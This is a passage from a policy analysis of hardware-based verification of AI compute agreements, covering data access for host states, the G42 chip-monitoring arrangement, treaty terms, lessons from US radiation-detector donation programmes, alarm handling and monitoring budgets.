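|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Full copy, in daily batches | Full copy | None | Full copy | Copy on request |
| Power readings | Hourly totals | All | None | Hourly totals | None |
| Readable traffic | None | All | None | None | None |
| Verdicts | All | All | None | All | All |
| Customer register | All | Its own customers | None | Totals per customer | Number of customers above the limit |
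| Repair records | All | All | Faults in its own devices | All | Length of any outage |

A supplier that is also a party to the agreement would see only what other parties see. Its engineers need fault reports to improve their devices, but they don't need the readings.

If C hosted the equipment but could not read its output, it would bear most of the risks and get few of the benefits. C would have to guard the site, admit foreign technicians, and accept the chance of espionage or an outage. If the verifier then accused the operator of a secret training run, C might face sanctions without evidence of its own to contest the charge or to tell a real violation from a pretext. C's regulator would also learn nothing about the country's most powerful computers, although it might need that information to enforce C's laws.

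Equal access would require C's regulator to receive the hashes at the same time as the verifier, so that nobody could alter or withhold them in between. C could afford to store them, since a year of hashes would fit on roughly €7,000 of hard drives at the prices used earlier. C would also need the right to choose some of the records for re-execution. If it chose 5% of the 3,200 daily checks, or 160, and 0.1% of the records were false, it would have a 15% chance of picking at least one false record on any given day and a 96% chance over twenty days. C could therefore reach its own conclusion within a month without paying for another cluster.

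The result would still depend on the computers that carry out the check. To be equal in substance, C would need to choose one of the trusted computers in the evaluation environment, even if it shared that computer with other small states. It would also need someone who could explain a mismatch, and the right to demand that the check be repeated with its own expert present.

A state that checks others needs the same rights at their sites. If State A received only C's verdicts and nothing from data centres in the United States and China, it would learn about the 20,000 chips nearby but not about the millions that could affect it more. Access limited to the region would require little of the great powers and would be a poor deal for A.

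### Monitoring in return for chips: G42

The UAE is the clearest current example of a country accepting monitoring to get chips. In November 2025 the United States approved sales to G42 of chips equivalent to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that the company met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). In February 2026 G42 announced the monitoring plan mentioned earlier, which it calls an assurance framework.

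G42 describes two layers. The first, a "Regulated Technology Environment" for American chips, includes staff screening, access controls, logging, and barriers between permitted and other uses. The second, a "Common Operating Picture", would produce the continuous reports on the chips. The company also intends to use cryptographic methods to track computing down to individual tokens, but it hasn't published a design that outsiders could test. By April 2026 the first layer was operating, but G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the second, according to a State Department announcement quoted in Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

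The readings would go mainly from the UAE to the United States. Combs's *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* reports that Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress the system could give American policymakers "total transparency". The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes real-time visibility for US partners into every workload. Neither account mentions Emirati access to comparable readings from American data centres. If the reports are detailed enough, tracking every token could also reveal when Emirati ministries are busy and which of them use AI most, whereas a hash-only tap would reveal far less.

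Helberg called the arrangement voluntary. No law forced G42 to propose it, but the State Department has tied continued access to chips to "demonstrable security compliance", so refusing would have put that access at risk. Even after these concessions, the licence exemption that the United States gave G42 and its cloud division, Core42, in July 2026 lets them buy advanced chips only until 6 April 2027. To keep buying after that, they must become "US companies" or obtain new approval. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found that export control experts had never seen such a condition and did not know how the companies could meet it. It might mean registering in an American state or selling a majority stake.

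June Park, a political economist, expects Abu Dhabi to keep its licence-free status without restructuring the company. She told EnterpriseAM in *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) that the ambiguity will last as long as Washington sees commercial interest and no evidence of risk. That may be tolerable for a country that has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and hosts American forces. State C can't offer comparable investment or bases, and if its approval expired after nine months, it would be constantly negotiating to keep its only large data centre supplied.

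### Do the terms bind weak states more than strong ones?

The G42 case supports a general objection to supplied monitoring. A state that needs chips has to accept inspection, while the state that sells them decides what to disclose about its own chips. The November rule exempts American-owned recipients in the five newly restricted countries from the licence requirement, and the Chip Security Act would exempt chips inside the United States. Nuclear safeguards have a similar imbalance, because the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty can choose which facilities to open to the IAEA and the treaty's other members can't.

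The recipient gets access to chips in return, which can make the exchange worthwhile for both sides, but that access doesn't tell it what the seller does with its own chips. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, presents the Gulf approvals as a "plug-and-play" model that would let countries in East Africa and South Asia connect to American AI infrastructure. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly recommends voluntary verification that rewards trustworthy buyers with easier access. The later requirement that G42 become American shows that the seller can also demand more once the buyer has built around its products.

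Buyers may have more bargaining power than this suggests. CSIS warns that tracking features could drive customers to suppliers in Europe, Israel or elsewhere, and compares these customers to allies that reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet partly because of American control over its software. The threat is weak for now because, according to EnterpriseAM, no rival matches Nvidia's best chips for training, and Nvidia's American competitors need the same export approvals. Countries that only want to run models trained by others have more choice than those that want to train their own.

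A stronger reply is that an agreement on AI could place the heaviest burden on the strongest states. Because most AI compute is in the United States and China, rules that applied to every cluster above a threshold would put most of the taps and inspectors in those two countries, and State A would host none. This depends on the two powers accepting the same devices they ask others to install, and the test-ban treaty suggests they might not. Its obligations are equal, and the United States and Russia host more stations than anyone else, yet thirty years after it opened for signature it is still not in force. The United States and China have never ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

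The objection therefore succeeds against a bilateral deal like G42's, in which one government sets the conditions and reads the results, but it is much weaker against an agreement that covers the suppliers' own data centres. C could protect itself by agreeing to start its full package only when equivalent monitoring was running at an agreed number of American and Chinese sites, with the right to suspend the most intrusive parts if that monitoring stopped. Until that monitoring began, C could accept chip counts and a customer register, which it needs for its own regulation anyway.

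### Terms to settle before the equipment ships

| Term | What the agreement should specify for state C |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | The verifier may use readings only to check the agreement's rules. Use for export enforcement or policing needs C's written consent each time. |
| Relocation | Each device has a registered address. Moving it requires approval from C and the owner, plus any new export authorisation. |
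| Inspection | C may examine devices before installation and after removal. Visiting inspectors look for misuse as well as cheating. |
| Changes to the terms | No party can add conditions alone. If a supplier's export law changes, equipment already delivered stays in use for a fixed period. |
| Return | The owner gives at least six months' notice and pays for removal. C isn't in breach while it waits for a replacement. |
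| Lost records | The operator reports a loss within days and keeps a second encrypted copy at another site. Inspectors visit more often until the records are complete again. |
| Change of government | Obligations pass to the successor. If nobody controls the site, the agency may erase its devices' keys and remove the devices. |
| Withdrawal | Monitoring continues through a notice period. The agency then recovers its equipment, and the operator keeps past records for a final check. |

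The clause on lost records is needed because an honest operator that lost data in an attack would fail every check on the missing period. Strikes damaged two of Amazon's facilities in the UAE in March 2026, and six months later the company said it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there. The second copy of the records should be in a place the operator trusts, with the keys stored separately.

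The return clause has a precedent in nuclear trade. The US Atomic Energy Act requires most agreements on civil nuclear cooperation to let the United States demand its materials and equipment back if the partner tests a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement. Such a right is hard to enforce if the government refuses. When the Afghan government collapsed in August 2021, about $7 billion of American-supplied military equipment was still in the country, and the Taliban took over much of it. The surest way to protect C's neighbours is to ship only equipment that wouldn't be dangerous if seized. A new regime that seized the taps would get some FPGAs and splitters, and it couldn't use the devices to forge records if they erased their signing keys when opened. The erasure must not affect the AI chips, or it would become an enforcement function.

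The regime would also acquire the operator's 20,000 AI chips, though the programme didn't supply them. Agreements can do little about that beyond requiring inspectors to report the loss of the site at once, so that other parties know the cluster is no longer monitored.

An orderly withdrawal leaves more time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea gave little warning in December 2002, when it removed the IAEA's seals, disabled the agency's cameras and expelled its inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty the following month. Three months would be long for an AI agreement, because C's cluster could complete six training runs of 10²⁵ operations in that time. The notice period therefore protects the other parties only if the taps keep running until its last day and any attempt to disconnect them early is itself a violation.

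## Installing, staffing and maintaining the equipment

Equipment supplied on good terms is still useless if nobody responds to its alarms or repairs it. Cankaya's system overview excludes secure installation and fault investigation, so the sequence below is a proposal. The best evidence on what goes wrong comes from US programmes that gave radiation detectors to other countries.

### From site survey to removal

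In this table, the visiting team is a group of international specialists, and the witnesses are the operator and the verifier. State C's regulator may attend every step.

| Step | What C's own staff can do | What needs a visiting team | Must both sides witness it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site survey | Supply building plans and records of power cuts | Trace the cables and measure the optical links | Yes |
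| Delivery under seal | Clear customs, check seal numbers, guard the store | Choose and ship the laboratory samples | Yes, when anyone opens a crate |
| Joint installation | Mount cameras and power meters | Fit splitters and taps | Yes |
| Baseline testing | Respond to planted faults | Run test jobs and interpret the readings | Yes |
| Routine operation | Guard the site, log visitors, check power and cables | Inspect a random sample of splitters and seals | Only the sample inspections |
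| Repair | Replace a failed unit with a sealed spare | Diagnose the failed unit in a laboratory | Yes |
| Removal | Disconnect meters and cameras, pack and ship | Erase keys, remove splitters and taps | Yes |

The surveyors look for any cable that leaves the building without passing a planned tap. They also log every power cut and link failure for at least a month, because these outages determine how many false alarms the site will produce. After delivery, the random samples go to the laboratories for destructive examination, which may delay installation by several weeks.

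Local electricians can do much of the installation, but fitting a splitter means unplugging a working link, and a bad joint could cut off customers. To set the baseline, the team runs jobs of known size, such as a short training run, and records their network traffic and power use. It then causes faults on purpose by cutting the power to a tap, unplugging a cable and altering a stored record. Cankaya considers such testing necessary to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. The team should repeat the tests whenever the operator changes the network or adds chips.

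Technicians replace whole units instead of opening them, so C needs people who can follow a procedure and keep good records more than it needs electronics engineers.

### What happened to donated radiation detectors

In 1998 the US Department of Energy began installing radiation detectors at Russian border crossings to catch smuggled nuclear material. The programme, called the Second Line of Defense, later expanded to other countries. Its Megaports branch, started in 2003, equipped foreign seaports. American teams surveyed each port, measured its natural background radiation, installed the detectors and trained local officers. The United States then paid for about three years of maintenance before handing everything over.

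The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published several reports on this work under the title *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*. GAO (2006) examined seven programmes at three departments, GAO (2012) examined Megaports, and GAO (2016) examined the programme formed by merging Megaports with the original one.

| Audit | Reach | Spending |
|---|---|---|
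| 2006 | 36 countries | $178 million from fiscal 1994 to 2005 |
| 2012, Megaports only | 42 of 100 planned ports | About $850 million by December 2011 |
| 2016 | 575 sites in 53 countries, plus 96 mobile detectors | $1.03 billion from fiscal 2011 to 2015 |

The equipment did help catch smugglers. In one country, police told the auditors about 21 cases over ten years, which led to more than 50 convictions. Many of those cases involved the donated detectors. Thirteen countries with equipped ports reported about 155 seizures of radioactive material. The Dutch government was satisfied enough to replace four American monitors in Rotterdam with more than 40 of its own.

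Elsewhere, people often ignored the alarms. According to GAO's 2012 audit, American officials at one Caribbean port, who worked in the room next to the monitoring staff, heard alarms ring unanswered for several hours to a week. A port in another country had about 200 alarms a day, but its officers did a second, more precise scan on only two or three containers. They had some reason to be selective, since bananas, fertiliser and ceramic tiles are naturally radioactive and the shipping papers usually explained the alarm, but smugglers can falsify those papers. The four equipped ports in Panama scanned less than 1% of their containers, partly because most containers there are only moved from one ship to another. Two terminal operators refused to scan more because they saw no economic benefit.

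Repairs were also slow. The Energy Department found in 2005 that failures at many older sites went unattended, often for months. No department had taken responsibility for about 1,000 handheld detectors, and GAO saw border guards in Georgia using one last calibrated in 1997, although it needed calibrating every year. Many border posts also lacked reliable fibre links or electricity, so the United States had to supply generators.

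Rich countries have trouble with maintenance too. On the US-Mexico border, 166 of 361 large cargo scanners were out of order at some point between fiscal 2019 and 2023, some for as long as 344 days, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Dinged on Port of Entry Inspections in OIG Report*. But the US Department of Homeland Security found that most of its ageing radiation monitors could last until at least 2030 with proactive maintenance and a stock of spare parts, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Finds That Legacy RPMs, With Proper Maintenance, Can Last Until 2030*.

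Handover took much longer than planned. In its budget request for fiscal 2013, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency expected partner countries to take over all the equipment by 2017. Three years later it expected this by 2023. At the end of fiscal 2015, partners were paying for upkeep at 453 of the 575 sites, or 79%. But about 45% of all the sites, and more than half of the 453, were in Russia, which had taken over its equipment by 2013 and ended most nuclear security cooperation with the United States the following year. American officials no longer knew the condition of the Russian sites. In Ukraine, the government lost control of 84 monitors after 2014, and the fighting destroyed 29 of them.

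Part of the problem was that the Megaports managers measured success by the number of ports equipped. They still counted Southampton in Britain, where they had closed the installation in 2010. A programme for state C should instead publish the share of hours with complete records and the time its staff take to answer an alarm. If its supply of chips depended on working monitors, C's operator would also have a stronger incentive to maintain them than the Panamanian terminals had.

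American officials in the detector programmes also worried that smugglers could bribe border guards, who were often poorly paid, to switch off detectors. They therefore linked sites to regional and national command centres, so that several officials would see the same alarm. State C could similarly send each alarm to the operator, the verifier and its own regulator at once.

### Building up the regulator

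Someone in C's government has to license the site, keep the register of chips and know what to do when an alarm arrives. The closest model is COMPASS, which the IAEA launched in 2020 to help states whose nuclear authorities lack laws, money or expertise. According to IAEA's *Progress brief Year 1 of the 2024–2026 cycle*, the pilot ran from September 2020 to March 2023 and helped Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan adopt new laws, regulations or procedures and improve their technical capabilities. A Malaysian regulator quoted in IAEA's *COMPASS* said that in two years it helped the country review its regulations, write technical guidelines and licence conditions, and improve its training.

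These reports come from the agency that runs the programme, and new regulations don't prove that a country now tracks its nuclear material better. The IAEA plans to evaluate over the long term whether tracking has improved.

Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana joined the IAEA scheme in January 2024. In each country, an expert mission looks for gaps in six areas, including the law, import and export controls, inspections and staffing. The IAEA and the government then agree on a work plan with deadlines, and the agency finds up to three partner countries with relevant experience. Half of the 16 activities in the first year were opening events and bilateral meetings. Bolivia's expert mission finished in March 2025, 14 months after the country joined. At that pace, work with State C's regulator should begin at least a year before the first tap arrives. State A, which needs no devices, would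 need little from the programme besides this kind of help.

COMPASS depends mainly on voluntary contributions, and nine countries had given money to the current cycle by the time of the brief. Voluntary funding is a risky way to pay for permanent monitoring. When the US administration proposed cutting the Megaports budget by 85% for fiscal 2013, the managers suspended negotiations with 17 countries and cancelled planned deployments in five others. They paid for maintenance up to three years in advance to keep their promises to some existing partners. A supplier could give C the same protection by depositing several years of running costs before installation.

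### When a device goes silent or a check fails

A tap might stop sending hashes because of a power cut or because someone has disabled it to hide a violation. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If the verifier accepts every anomaly as a malfunction, a cheat can always blame the equipment, but treating every bug as a breach will soon destroy the agreement through false accusations. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons as an example of what can happen when governments escalate over ambiguous evidence.

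The problem also weakens deterrence. In the model Cankaya uses, a party that wants to stay undetected won't cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If checks have a 96% chance of finding a false record, but the operator can pass off half of those findings as faults, the chance of being caught falls to 48%.

Poor infrastructure makes this worse because it adds alarms with innocent causes. The next table uses invented numbers to compare a site with good power and communications, a site with poor ones, and the second site after the programme has added batteries and a sealed recorder that stores hashes until the link returns.

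| Causes of silence in a year | Good infrastructure | Poor infrastructure | Poor, with batteries and recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cuts | 2 | 100 | 5 |
| Link failures | 6 | 150 | 3 |
| Device faults | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **False alarms** | **11** | **253** | **11** |

If one real violation every ten years also caused a silence, about one alarm in 111 would be genuine at the good site, but only one in 2,531 at the poor site. Staff who answer five false alarms a week will probably start ignoring them, as the port officers did. The batteries and the recorder reduce the rate to 11 false alarms a year and would cost very little compared with the chips.

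The programme should also connect each tap to the same protected power supply as the network equipment it monitors. A power failure would then usually stop both, so no traffic would pass unrecorded. A tap that lost power while the link it monitors kept working would be much more suspicious.

The total time without monitoring matters as much as the number of alarms, because an operator could save a training run when monitoring resumed and continue it during the next gap. C's cluster needs about 350 hours to reach 10²⁵ operations. If each repair took up to 24 hours, 11 gaps would total at most 264 hours, which is too short for one run, but 253 gaps could total 6,072 hours, enough for 17. The agreement should therefore limit the total hours of missing records in a year, for instance to half the time a forbidden run would take.

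Failed checks need a similar allowance. At 3,200 checks a day, the evaluation environment would examine about 1.17 million records a year. If accidents damaged one record in 100,000, about 12 checks a year would fail without any cheating. If power cuts during disk writes raised that rate to one in 10,000, about 117 would fail.

A second sample can help distinguish accidental damage from cheating. After a record fails a check, the verifier could check another 1,000 records from the same period. If accidents damage one record in 100,000, there is a 99% chance that all 1,000 would pass. If the operator had falsified even 1% of that period's records, at least one record in the sample would almost certainly fail. This test is weaker right after a power cut, which can damage many neighbouring records at once, so inspectors should compare the failures with the power log. The test also can't identify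 a single false record, and one such record could matter under a ban on particular uses but not under a cap on training runs.

For state C, the response could have four stages:

| Time limit | If a device goes silent | If a check fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The inspector on duty checks the power, cable and seal. All parties receive the same alert. | The evaluation clusters repeat the check to rule out an error of their own. |
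| 24 hours | Both sides watch a technician install a sealed spare. | The operator supplies its second copy of the record and the technical settings. |
| 3 days | Inspectors review camera footage, count chips and study detailed power readings for the gap. | The verifier checks 1,000 more records from the same period. |
| 7 days | A joint team reports a fault, a violation or no explanation. | The same team reports on the same terms. |

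The seven-day limit is half the time C's cluster needs for a forbidden run, which leaves the other parties time to respond. A laboratory may need longer to examine a failed device, so the first report could be provisional. The operator keeps its chips running at every stage, so breaking a tap can't shut down the data centre.

An unexplained result should use up part of the annual allowance without counting as either a violation or an innocent fault. Once the allowance ran out, inspections would become more frequent until the records had again been complete for some months. The parties can also reduce the number of false alarms the equipment produces. HSToday reports that new software cut nuisance alarms from radiation monitors tenfold at one US seaport.

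### A budget for state C

Suppose state C's data centre cost $1 billion, or $50,000 per chip including the building and network. The budget below covers five years of the first package, without taps inside the network. Tap prices come from Cankaya, and the archive's cost is based on the storage estimate given earlier. The number of trainees is based on Megaports, which had trained 2,559 foreign officials by the end of 2011, or roughly 60 per port. All wages and other unit costs are assumptions.

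| Item | Basis | Five-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Edge taps | 15 FPGAs at $5,000, 30 transceivers at $450 | $0.09 million |
| Spares and laboratory samples | 10 more FPGAs, 20 more transceivers | $0.06 million |
| Power meters | 2,500 at $200 | $0.5 million |
| Cameras, seals, batteries, trusted computers | Lump sum | $0.5 million |
| Operator's archive | One year of readable traffic | $5 million |
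| **Devices** | | **About $6.2 million** |
| Inspectors | 2 on duty at all times: 10 people at $250,000 a year | $12.5 million |
| Extra guards | 4 posts at all times: 20 people at $15,000 a year | $1.5 million |
| Technicians | 4 people at $40,000 a year | $0.8 million |
| Training | 60 people at first, then 20 a year, at $5,000 each | $0.7 million |
| Visiting specialists | 80 weeks of work at $7,000 a week | $0.6 million |
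| **People** | | **About $16.1 million** |

Staffing each post around the clock takes five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,750 of them. On these assumptions, people cost more than two and a half times as much as devices. The total is about $22 million, or 2.2% of the price of the data centre. The edge taps account for less than 0.5% of the total.

Resident inspectors account for most of the difference. In 2024 the IAEA made more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities, an average of about 2.3 each, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*. If four inspectors instead made week-long visits to C at that rate, staffing would cost only about $3.9 million over five years, less than the devices. But the visits would be more than five months apart, long enough for 11 forbidden training runs, and the verifier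 would have nobody there to answer an alarm within an hour.

Internal taps would add $2 million to $15 million, which could also make the devices cost more than the staff. This would happen once the taps cost about $10 million, or 1% of the data centre's price. The real threshold is probably higher, because C would have to hire network engineers to maintain the taps.

A programme also has costs outside the countries it helps. By December 2011, Megaports had spent 36% of its money on work not tied to particular countries, such as project management, equipment testing and outreach. The same share would add about $12.5 million to C's $22 million, although one help desk and one store of spares could serve many states.

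Installation can also cost far more than the price of a device suggests. In 2006, replacing an old radiation monitor with a similar one usually cost less than $5,000 plus installation, while a complete modern site cost up to $1 million. Better detectors explain part of the difference. Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *Ukraine Conflict Destroyed $3.9M in U.S. Nuclear Smuggling Detection Equipment* (2016) puts the value of 29 destroyed monitors at $3.9 million, or about $134,000 each. At that price, more than half the cost of a $1 million site with three monitors would have gone to communications, construction and training.

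Percentages are especially misleading for small clusters. At $50,000 per chip, state B's 500 chips would be worth $25 million. Estimating an edge tap at 0.01% of that gives $2,500, half the price of one FPGA. Staff costs hardly shrink with cluster size, because one guard post takes five people whether the building holds 500 chips or 20,000. State C's $16 million staff cost would equal 64% of the value of B's cluster, and keeping even one inspector on duty at all times would cost 25% of that value.

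B's package has no taps or resident inspectors. Sending two inspectors for a week four times a year, plus employing two local officials at $40,000 each, would cost about $680,000 over five years, or 2.7% of the cluster's value. If negotiators lowered the cap so far that B needed continuous monitoring, it would probably be cheaper to move B's chips into a larger monitored data centre and give its universities remote access.

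### Handover and removal

Before handover, the detector programme required a country to have its own instructors and training courses, a maintenance schedule, a system for managing spare parts and a way to pay for it all, according to GAO's 2016 audit. Staff at the American laboratories still doubted that some partners could ever take full responsibility. Turnover was another difficulty. The auditors interviewed the head of one country's law enforcement agency and learned the next day that he had been replaced. Training therefore has to continue for as long as the equipment is in use.

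State C could take over the guards, perimeter cameras, power meters and first response to alarms after about three years. Inspectors would test its staff by planting faults without warning and timing the response. The international agency should keep control of the taps, seals and signing keys, and continue to pay the resident inspectors, because the taps may one day have to provide evidence against C's own government, whereas the radiation detectors helped partner countries find smugglers.

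Removal begins with a last joint check that the operator's records match the hashes. The inspectors then erase the devices' keys and the trusted computers' memory before C examines the equipment. The visiting team must also remove the splitters, because a splitter left on a cable gives a wiretapper a ready connection. After the final checks, the operator deletes any data it stored only for verification.

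The agency also needs an accurate list of every device and its location. In 2006 no US department had a complete list of the donated radiation detectors, so programme managers couldn't tell which ones still worked or whether two departments had supplied the same site. The money for removal should be set aside before installation. One global terminal operator was estimating the cost of removing the Megaports detectors itself, in case governments stopped using them.
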